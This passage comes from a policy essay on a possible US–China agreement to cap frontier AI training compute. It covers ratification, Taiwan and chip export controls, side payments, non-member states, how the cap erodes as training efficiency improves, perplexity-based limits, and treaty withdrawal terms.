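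Kreps and colleagues argue that senators trust an agreement more when a hawk has signed it. If they are right, and if Trump wanted an agreement, he might get it through the Senate with fewer concessions than a Democrat would need.

### Who has to agree in China

China's formal process is easier than America's. Under a 1990 law, the Foreign Ministry and the relevant ministry submit a treaty to the State Council, China's cabinet. The most important treaties, and any that conflict with Chinese law, then go to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress for ratification. The State Council can approve many lesser agreements itself. The Standing Committee follows the Communist Party leadership and is very unlikely to reject a treaty that Xi wants.

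China might sign an AI treaty and not ratify it. It signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996 but has never ratified it, probably because it is waiting for the United States to do so first. If the US Senate stalled on an AI treaty, China could also delay ratification, even if no one there openly opposed the treaty.

The harder bargaining would happen inside the Chinese government, before a text reached the Standing Committee. The Foreign Ministry could negotiate a compute cap, but other bodies would have to make it work. The Cyberspace Administration supervises AI services offered to the public, and the industry ministry promotes the companies that a cap would restrain. Inspections would need the cooperation of the Ministry of State Security, whose job includes catching foreign spies, and of the armed forces, which answer to the Communist Party through Xi's Central Military Commission.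 A 2023 revision extended the counter-espionage law to documents and data that bear on national security. An engineer who showed training records to an American inspector could be prosecuted unless the agreement changed the law or the authorities gave explicit permission.

Soviet history suggests such bodies can matter a great deal. *Cold Dawn* (1973), John Newhouse's history of SALT I, recounts how a Soviet general asked the Americans not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of his own civilian colleagues. Soviet leaders overruled their generals on inspections only under Gorbachev, nearly two decades after the talks began.

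Companies and local governments can also weaken a policy after the leadership has adopted it. In 2021 China banned cryptocurrency mining, which uses large numbers of specialised computers. China's measured share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell to zero that summer but had recovered to about a fifth by January 2022, according to estimates from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Some miners had apparently kept operating in secret. Frontier training is easier to police than mining because only a few companies do it and each needs far more computing power in one place. The authorities would also take a ban more seriously if breaking it could cause a crisis with Washington. Even so, local officials who had invested in data centres would have a reason to overlook violations, and an American government that found a violation could not easily tell whether Beijing had ordered it.

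China has more national AI regulation to build on than the United States. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made this comparison in *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper 环球时报 (Global Times). She pointed to China's special rules for humanlike AI and AI agents, and doubted that Washington would follow Trump's remarks on guardrails with federal action. But China's main rules on generative AI, issued in 2023, exempt models that developers do not offer to the public. A cap on training would need new rules in both countries, and Chinese companies that hope to catch up would have as much reason to resist them as American companies that want to stay ahead.

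## Taiwan, chips, trade and countries outside an AI agreement

An AI agreement between the United States and China could fail because of a dispute about something else, even if both governments wanted the agreement. China has already broken off one set of arms control talks with the United States over Taiwan.

### The nuclear talks of November 2023

On 6 November 2023, Chinese and American officials met in Washington for their first talks on nuclear arms control in nearly five years, according to Kuramitsu's *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* (2023). The Americans asked China to be more open about its growing arsenal and to discuss practical ways to reduce risks. The Chinese side stressed "mutual respect". A senior American official said afterwards, "I wouldn't say we learned anything new from them". The two sides set no date for another meeting.

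Liang and Kuramitsu (2024) reported in *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* that by June 2024 China had declined to schedule a second meeting and had not substantively answered three American proposals. On 17 July Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian blamed repeated American arms sales to Taiwan, which he said had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the nuclear talks, according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). China would resume the talks only if the United States respected China's "core interests". The State Department replied that tying the talks to Taiwan "undermines strategic stability" and makes an arms race more likely.

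Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, lists four arms packages the United States had approved for Taiwan since the November meeting, worth just over $1 billion in total. Nearly two thirds of that came in June, when China was already refusing to set a date for further talks, so Taiwan was probably not the only reason China suspended them. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, points to American tariffs, limits on Chinese access to technology and military activity near China.

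China kept talking to the United States about some subjects. The two governments had opened a dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and in November Biden and Xi issued their statement on human control of nuclear weapons. The dispute over Taiwan ended talks in which the United States wanted China to reveal more, but it did not end those that required little of China. A compute cap with inspections would require China to reveal a great deal.

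### Why AI talks are more exposed

Taiwan is technically relevant to an AI agreement because its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, whereas American arms sales to Taiwan had no technical connection with Chinese warheads. An agreement that tracked chips from the factory would need Taiwanese production records, but China considers Taiwan part of its territory and would object if Taiwan joined as a state. Taiwan's manufacturers might instead report to a technical body, without their government signing anything.

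American officials have tried to keep AI talks with China separate from chip export controls. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that they left the controls out of their September proposal. The White House summit that month did not resolve the issues of Taiwan and competition over technology, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

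It is hard to keep AI talks separate from chip restrictions, partly because the same people handle both. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for the dialogue in Shenzhen to share AI testing methods and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Within a week, the Commerce Department released new chip restrictions. Its Bureau of Industry and Security said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written them.

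### American chip controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but not consistently. In January 2026 the Trump administration lifted its ban on selling Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese buyers, subject to a 25 percent export tax. By May no sale was final, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said China's own policy was an obstacle, according to The Washington Times.

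Chinese companies had also been renting American chips in data centres abroad. The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, restricts this. According to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. Data centres already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States.

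The threshold equals about 760 H100s. Running at half their theoretical speed, that many chips would reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ operations in about a month. A rule meant to slow China therefore allows training runs that the draft treaty would forbid.

On 17 November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over a US rule restricting remote access to advanced chips (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it broke understandings between the two countries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Xi still met Trump two days later. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls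 open. BigGo Finance, an aggregator, reports that the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but this needs better confirmation (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates how much two American policies would change the gap in AI computing power between the United States and China. It compares all the AI computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad.

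| American policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent computing from American cloud providers | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls on chips and rented computing | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

American controls matter much more in these estimates if China struggles to make its own chips. If China succeeds, strict enforcement only raises the American advantage in 2030 from threefold to fivefold. The United States would therefore have more to bargain with in 2027 than it might have later, and a Chinese government confident in its own factories would have a reason to wait. Rhodium expects Washington to follow neither policy fully, partly out of fear of Chinese retaliation.

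### Threatening to slow China down

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

Their premise is plausible. China has refused to join nuclear talks while its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones, and the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for a similar reason. But the premise creates a difficulty for the threat, as some invented numbers show. Suppose China values a race on present terms at 50, a race with far fewer chips at 30, and an agreement at 40. It would refuse the agreement today, but accept it if it believed refusing meant losing the chips.

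This works only if signing the agreement protects China from the restrictions. If Beijing expects to lose the chips anyway, the agreement might be worth only 20 to it, because it would be behind and forbidden to catch up, and it would do better to keep racing. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented the November rule as a way to stop companies evading existing controls, and did not offer to lift it in return for an AI agreement. The rule therefore adds to the pressure on China without yet giving it a reason to sign.

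Goldstein and Salib want to use other issues to secure a treaty. Linkage has a poor record in the four nuclear treaties, but most of it involved using the treaty to pursue some other aim. Russian deputies used START II to protest against the bombing of Yugoslavia, and Putin used New START to demand an end to American support for Ukraine.

The closest nuclear parallel is NATO's 1979 plan to station American missiles in Europe, which helped bring about the INF Treaty. The threat was useful because the United States could remove the missiles in return for Soviet cuts. Restrictions on chips could work the same way. But the treaty took eight years to reach and also required a new Soviet leader.

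Threats over ordinary trade look less promising. In 1974 Congress, at Senator Henry Jackson's urging, made normal trade terms for the Soviet Union depend on freer emigration. Moscow rejected the arrangement in January 1975, and emigration fell that year. China is also better able to retaliate than the Soviet Union was. It has reduced its dependence on the American market and has withheld critical minerals and magnets, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of such disruption led the Trump administration to relax its chip controls.

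That article also says China does not want the chips on offer, in which case threatening to withhold them would achieve nothing. But Chinese companies rented so many American chips abroad that the US government wrote a rule against it, and the Chinese government objected strongly. Most likely, the Chinese government wants to become independent of American chips, but its AI companies still need them. If so, threatening to withhold chips would have some force for the next few years.

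A threat may also be unnecessary. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is already the rational choice for each country. Wagman adds that this requires each side to be confident enough that the other is also holding back. If both claims are right, verification would help an agreement more than pressure would. Goldstein and Salib's case is stronger if China would rather race than stop while it is behind, and its refusal of nuclear talks makes that quite likely.

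### Paying for an agreement

Linkage can also take the form of a side payment, a benefit in another area that makes an agreement worth accepting and so, in Putnam's terms, widens a country's win-set. START I could not take effect until Ukraine gave up its claim to the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia in return for fuel for its power stations, American aid and promises to respect its borders, and the treaty entered into force that December. The fuel arrived, but Russia broke its promise on borders twenty years later. A benefit is more reliable if the other side can deliver it in stages while the agreement is in force.

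For AI, the obvious incentive to offer China would be access to computing power. Selling it chips would be risky, because China would keep them if the agreement collapsed and could use them for a breakout. Rented computing is safer because an American cloud provider can cut it off in minutes and see how much a customer uses. The November rule restricts this kind of access, so the United States could offer licences in return for inspections and renew them every few months. China would dislike depending on a supplier that could cut it off at any time, so it might ask for some chips as well.

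The United States would have to save chip access for an AI agreement. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* accuses the Trump administration of auctioning technology to the highest bidder. If Washington sells it for tax revenue or soybean purchases, it will have less to offer in exchange for a compute cap.

A side payment also exposes the agreement to disputes over the payment. In September the two countries extended their trade truce by only two months, and American officials complained that Chinese deliveries of rare earths were falling short, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). If the AI agreement depended on that truce, a dispute over minerals could stop inspections of data centres. It would be safer to make access to rented computing depend only on compliance with the AI agreement, and to attach no conditions to the incident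 channel, since the two governments would need it most when relations were bad.

### Countries outside the agreement

The United States and Russia were able to limit their nuclear forces for decades without China because China was far behind. In 2023 the Pentagon expected China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, still fewer than the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed each side. New missiles also need silos or submarines, so the United States and Russia had years of warning.

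China could not stay outside an AI agreement in the same way. The six-month lag that Scher and colleagues estimated is much shorter than China's disadvantage in computing power would suggest. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two thirds each year, a developer with one seventh of the computing power would need about 21 months to make up the difference through better methods alone. Chinese companies have apparently narrowed the gap in other ways, such as by concentrating their chips on fewer models and learning from published research.

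Other countries are further behind, but many governments could afford enough chips to reach the MIRI draft's cap. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost roughly $310 million before buildings and power, and running at half their peak speed, they could reach the cap in under three days. Fewer governments have the engineers to train a frontier model.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, would give these countries a head start. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, whose training exceeded the MIRI draft's cap, are both open-weight. A country outside the agreement could adapt such a model with far fewer chips than it would need to train one. The parties could stop their companies from publishing stronger models, but they could not recall copies already downloaded. The United States would need a new export rule to stop publication, because in November it abolished its classification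 for model weights. Countries outside the agreement are a more immediate problem than they were for nuclear treaties because, unlike a warhead, a trained model can be downloaded.

Companies might also move forbidden training abroad. The five countries named in the November rule are possible destinations, since the US government thinks chips sent there are at high risk of diversion to China. An agreement that covered only data centres in the United States and China would encourage companies to rent elsewhere. The rule's treatment of rented computing depends on where the customer has its headquarters. The two governments could use the same test and each forbid their own companies to exceed the cap anywhere in the world.

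An agreement between the United States and China would not bind a French or Emirati company, but the two countries could still deny it chips, as the MIRI draft proposes. They would have more control over outsiders than the nuclear powers had, who could not stop China from making warheads out of its own materials. Advanced AI chips depend on factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea, and machines from the Netherlands and Japan. If those suppliers cooperated, the United States and China could keep most other countries from building large new clusters, even if those countries never joined the agreement. If China learned to make its own competitive chips, it would also have to refuse to export them to outsiders. After years under American export controls, the Chinese government might want large concessions in return for helping to enforce new ones.

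## AI limits that go out of date, and how parties leave

A compute cap would weaken over time even if every country obeyed it, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of operations. A simple formula shows how quickly:

effective compute = cap × gᵗ

Here *g* is the factor by which training efficiency grows each year, and *t* is the number of years since the parties set the cap. Effective compute is the amount of compute that developers would have needed when the cap was set to train an equally capable model. If *g* is 3, a training run at the cap has three times as much effective compute after one year and nine times as much after two.

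### How fast a compute cap weakens

Scher and colleagues used a *g* of about 3 in 2025, but the true figure is uncertain. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, used language models released between 2012 and 2023 to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given performance falls. It found that this compute halved every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That puts *g* at about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. In 2025 Epoch AI used another method, comparing models' capability scores with their training compute to isolate the gains from better software. The results were higher than the 2024 estimate but broadly consistent with it.

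The table applies the 2024 range to the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ operations.

| Compute needed halves every | *g* | Effective compute after two years | After five years | Time until a capped run matches 10²⁶ operations today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 4.4 years |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 years |

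The last column shows roughly how long the cap would hold back models like today's best. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, some considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These included models that had pushed the frontier forward. If a frontier model needs only 10²⁵ operations, the 4.4 years in the middle row shrink to 2.2.

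backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this disclosure bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, since smaller ones could become dangerous sooner. A reply pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. David Sacks, for one, associates leading models with about 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He was objecting to a threshold of 10²⁵ for American safety rules, which Anthropic has favoured since June, because he thinks it would burden smaller developers. That objection has less force against a cap, which restrains the developers with the most computing power.

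Nobody knows whether past rates will continue. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best capability scores began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, though more compute, better methods or both could have caused that. AI systems now do some of the research, which could push *g* higher. But a cap would stop developers from testing new methods at large scale, and the MIRI draft would ban much of the research.

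The parties could lower the cap every year to compensate, but a lower cap is harder to check. If they halved a cap of 10²⁴ each year, it would be about 3 × 10²² after five years. Sixteen hidden H100s could reach that in six or seven weeks, instead of the four years they would need to reach the original cap. Even then, on the middle estimate, a capped run would be worth almost six times as much as at the start. Lowering the cap can keep the limit useful for a few more years, but eventually the permitted runs become too small for inspectors to find.

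### Limits on capability

A limit on capability would avoid this problem if the parties had a stable way to measure it, but most tests do not stay useful for long. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the best model scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93 percent, and companies have stopped reporting their scores. If a treaty had set its limit as an MMLU score, the parties would soon have been unable to use it to distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

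In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that progress in prediction underlies most other advances in AI. To measure perplexity, a developer takes text the model has never seen and records the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that came next. The average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities is the log-perplexity, and a lower value means better prediction. A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of 40 percent would have a log-perplexity of 0.92.

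OpenAI tested its models on its own internal source code, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached an agreed milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman built on this idea a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

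Better pretraining methods lower perplexity, so a perplexity limit would catch a more efficient training run that a compute cap would allow. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which it learns in pretraining, the first stage of training. It does not measure what the model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for solving problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 did about equally well at prediction but had capability scores of 127 and 149.

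Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that in OpenAI's own figures, perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A change in how the models divide text into fragments may have distorted the comparison. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 could have allowed most of what OpenAI released before 2026.

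Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

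*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity on ordinary text. An auditor would notice that, but other cases are less clear. If a company trains a model to predict several fragments of text at once, its perplexity might rise for a legitimate reason. Two governments could argue about that as inconclusively as the United States and Russia argued about the range of the 9M729 missile. The paper still supports a perplexity limit as a start, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance.

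Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much such a limit would miss. It separates the effects of perplexity and release date on the capability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight scores rose by 13.3. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress (the estimated range is about a third to three quarters of the present speed). Companies barred from improving pretraining would probably put more effort into the later stages, so the real slowdown could be smaller.

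Perplexity therefore tracks improvements in pretraining better than compute does, but it is harder for a foreign inspector to check. An inspector can count operations without running the model, whereas a perplexity test requires access to the model and a text that neither side has seen. A treaty could use both by setting the legal limit in compute and requiring the parties to reconsider it if a permitted run produced a model with lower perplexity than they expected.

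### Finke's study of exit terms

Most proposals for limiting AI say little about how the limits should end. Finke (2026), in the July workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines this question for an agreement between NATO's members and China that would cap training compute. Finke surveys treaties on weapons, the climate and the ozone layer, and finds that none specifies conditions under which its purpose is complete and the whole treaty ends. Their terms for ending mainly cover a state that wants to leave early. The table gives the terms in the texts of most of these treaties and adds the INF Treaty.

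| Treaty | Duration | Notice required to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then until two years after any party's notice | Two years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then a conference to decide on extension | Three months |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months |
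| INF Treaty, 1987 | Unlimited | Six months |
| START I, 1991 | 15 years, renewable for five years at a time | Six months |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, with an extension of up to five | Three months |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | One year, after the first three years |

Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing a cap by four criteria: whether they track the risk, whether everyone can tell that the parties have met them, how much freedom they leave each state, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully. Finke ranks the first criterion as the most important and the last as the least. An expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but the risk may be no lower when the date arrives. Waiting for progress in safety research would track the risk better, but the parties would have to agree on how much progress is enough.

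Finke proposes postponing that decision. The cap would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could also withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

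Finke's proposal is modelled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research before the Montreal Protocol set binding limits in 1987. Finke reverses the order for AI so that limits apply while the experts work, which is sensible because the technology moves so fast. But the proposal is mostly about when to loosen the cap, and in five years the cap would already have loosened a great deal by itself. On the middle estimate, a training run at the MIRI draft's cap would then achieve as much as a run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations does today, which is more than most of this year's Claude models used. The new organisation would therefore also need the power to propose a lower cap.

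### Testing the four months

Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. A member that wants to stay ahead has to be free of the cap by the time the outsider can use the data centre. According to Epoch AI data that Finke cites, the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt data centre is 12 months, and the fastest completed build of any frontier data centre took around four months. The notice period is meant to be short enough even for the fastest case.

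In the worst case, construction takes four months, and a four-month notice period is short enough only if the member gives notice on the day construction begins. If intelligence agencies take six weeks to discover the site, the member is not free of the agreement until five and a half months after construction begins, when the outsider could already have been training for six weeks. If construction takes 12 months, the same member has more than six months to spare. Four months is therefore roughly the longest notice period that fits the worst case, and any delay in detection would require a shorter one.

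The scenario also assumes a high cap, about as much compute as one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. The MIRI draft's cap is far lower, at 10²⁴ operations. A gigawatt data centre with 700,000 H100-class chips, running at half their theoretical speed, would reach that in under an hour. An outsider could do the same run in days with a few thousand chips in an existing building, so construction times would not matter. Finke accepts that the notice period would have to change if smaller facilities were enough.

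Most importantly, the scenario considers only the country that wants to leave. The countries that stay need time to find out why it is leaving, offer changes or prepare a response, so longer notice is safer for them. Four months' notice would be at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied, so most required more notice than Finke would.

A clause that lets members raise a limit together would be a better answer to Finke's scenario than withdrawal. After Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, Britain, France and the United States negotiated a new one, signed in March 1936, that let them build larger ships if a country outside the treaty did. They used this "escalator" clause in 1938, when Japan refused to say how big its new battleships were. An AI agreement could similarly let all members raise the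 cap if an outsider was about to pass it. The limits and inspections would continue, and no member would have to leave to keep up.

### Expiry dates and indefinite terms

Koremenos, a political scientist, argues in *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001) that states often limit an agreement's duration because they do not know who will gain most from it. They try it for a fixed period, learn how the benefits are distributed, and then renegotiate. Her main example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its members were not ready to accept permanently in 1968 but extended indefinitely in 1995. This fits AI well, because China might accept a five-year cap while it is behind but would be much less likely to accept one with no end date.

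Renegotiation is difficult, however, and may not happen, as with New START. That treaty might have lasted longer with an indefinite term. To leave it, Trump would have had to give notice and name the extraordinary events that justified withdrawal, and he might not have bothered, since he did not visibly exceed the limits after they expired. But he did go through that process to leave the INF Treaty, and an indefinite term would not have prevented Russia from suspending New START.

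The INF Treaty is usually cited as an example of the opposite problem, since it was permanent and could not adapt to China's missiles. But its permanence also kept it in force. Under New START's terms of ten years and one five-year extension, a treaty that began in 1988 would have ended by 2003. That might have spared the two governments the dispute over the 9M729, but it would also have meant losing sixteen years of limits, during much of which both sides complied.

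Finke's plan would repeat New START's weakness, since a single government could end the agreement after five years by refusing both the new conditions and the extension. The Washington Naval Treaty had a better default because it would have continued after 1936 if nobody had given notice. An AI agreement could likewise run for five years and then renew every two years unless a party objected. China could still leave, but the limits would not end just because a government was distracted or negotiations were deadlocked.

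### What happens between notice and exit

Koremenos and Nau also discuss withdrawal clauses as an incentive to join, since a state risks less by signing a treaty it can leave. But easy exit may not reduce cheating. Russia could have lawfully left the INF Treaty and cheated anyway. Making exit harder would not have helped, because it would have made secret violation more attractive.

A notice period is useful if the parties use it to negotiate. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. The suspension kept North Korea in the treaty for almost ten years, but it did not solve the problem, and North Korea announced its withdrawal again in 2003. Little came of the six months' notice before the United States withdrew from the INF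 Treaty, and the American and Russian governments had already suspended their obligations.

An AI agreement would need to keep its cap and inspections in force until the last day of the notice period. Otherwise the leaving country could start a forbidden training run at once and finish it within weeks. The commission could meet in the first few days to hear the country's reasons and consider a higher cap or an escalator clause. The other members could give notice too, so that they would be free of the limits at almost the same time, and could prepare to cut off the country's access to chips or cloud computing. The treaty could also forbid the leaving country from gathering chips in one place during the notice period. Satellites and inspectors would have a fair chance of detecting this.

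The end of the notice period would still be dangerous because of what Larsen and his co-authors call overhang, which is progress that developers have made but could not yet use. After five years under a cap of 10²⁴ operations per run, a country that left could immediately combine its improved methods with its largest data centres. On the middle estimate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would then achieve as much as one of 1.8 × 10²⁸ would today, and it would be a hundred times larger than any run the treaty had allowed the day before. A treaty could reduce the jump by raising the cap in stages after notice, for example tenfold every three months. A government in a hurry might refuse to wait, but one that only wanted a higher cap might be satisfied with the first increase.
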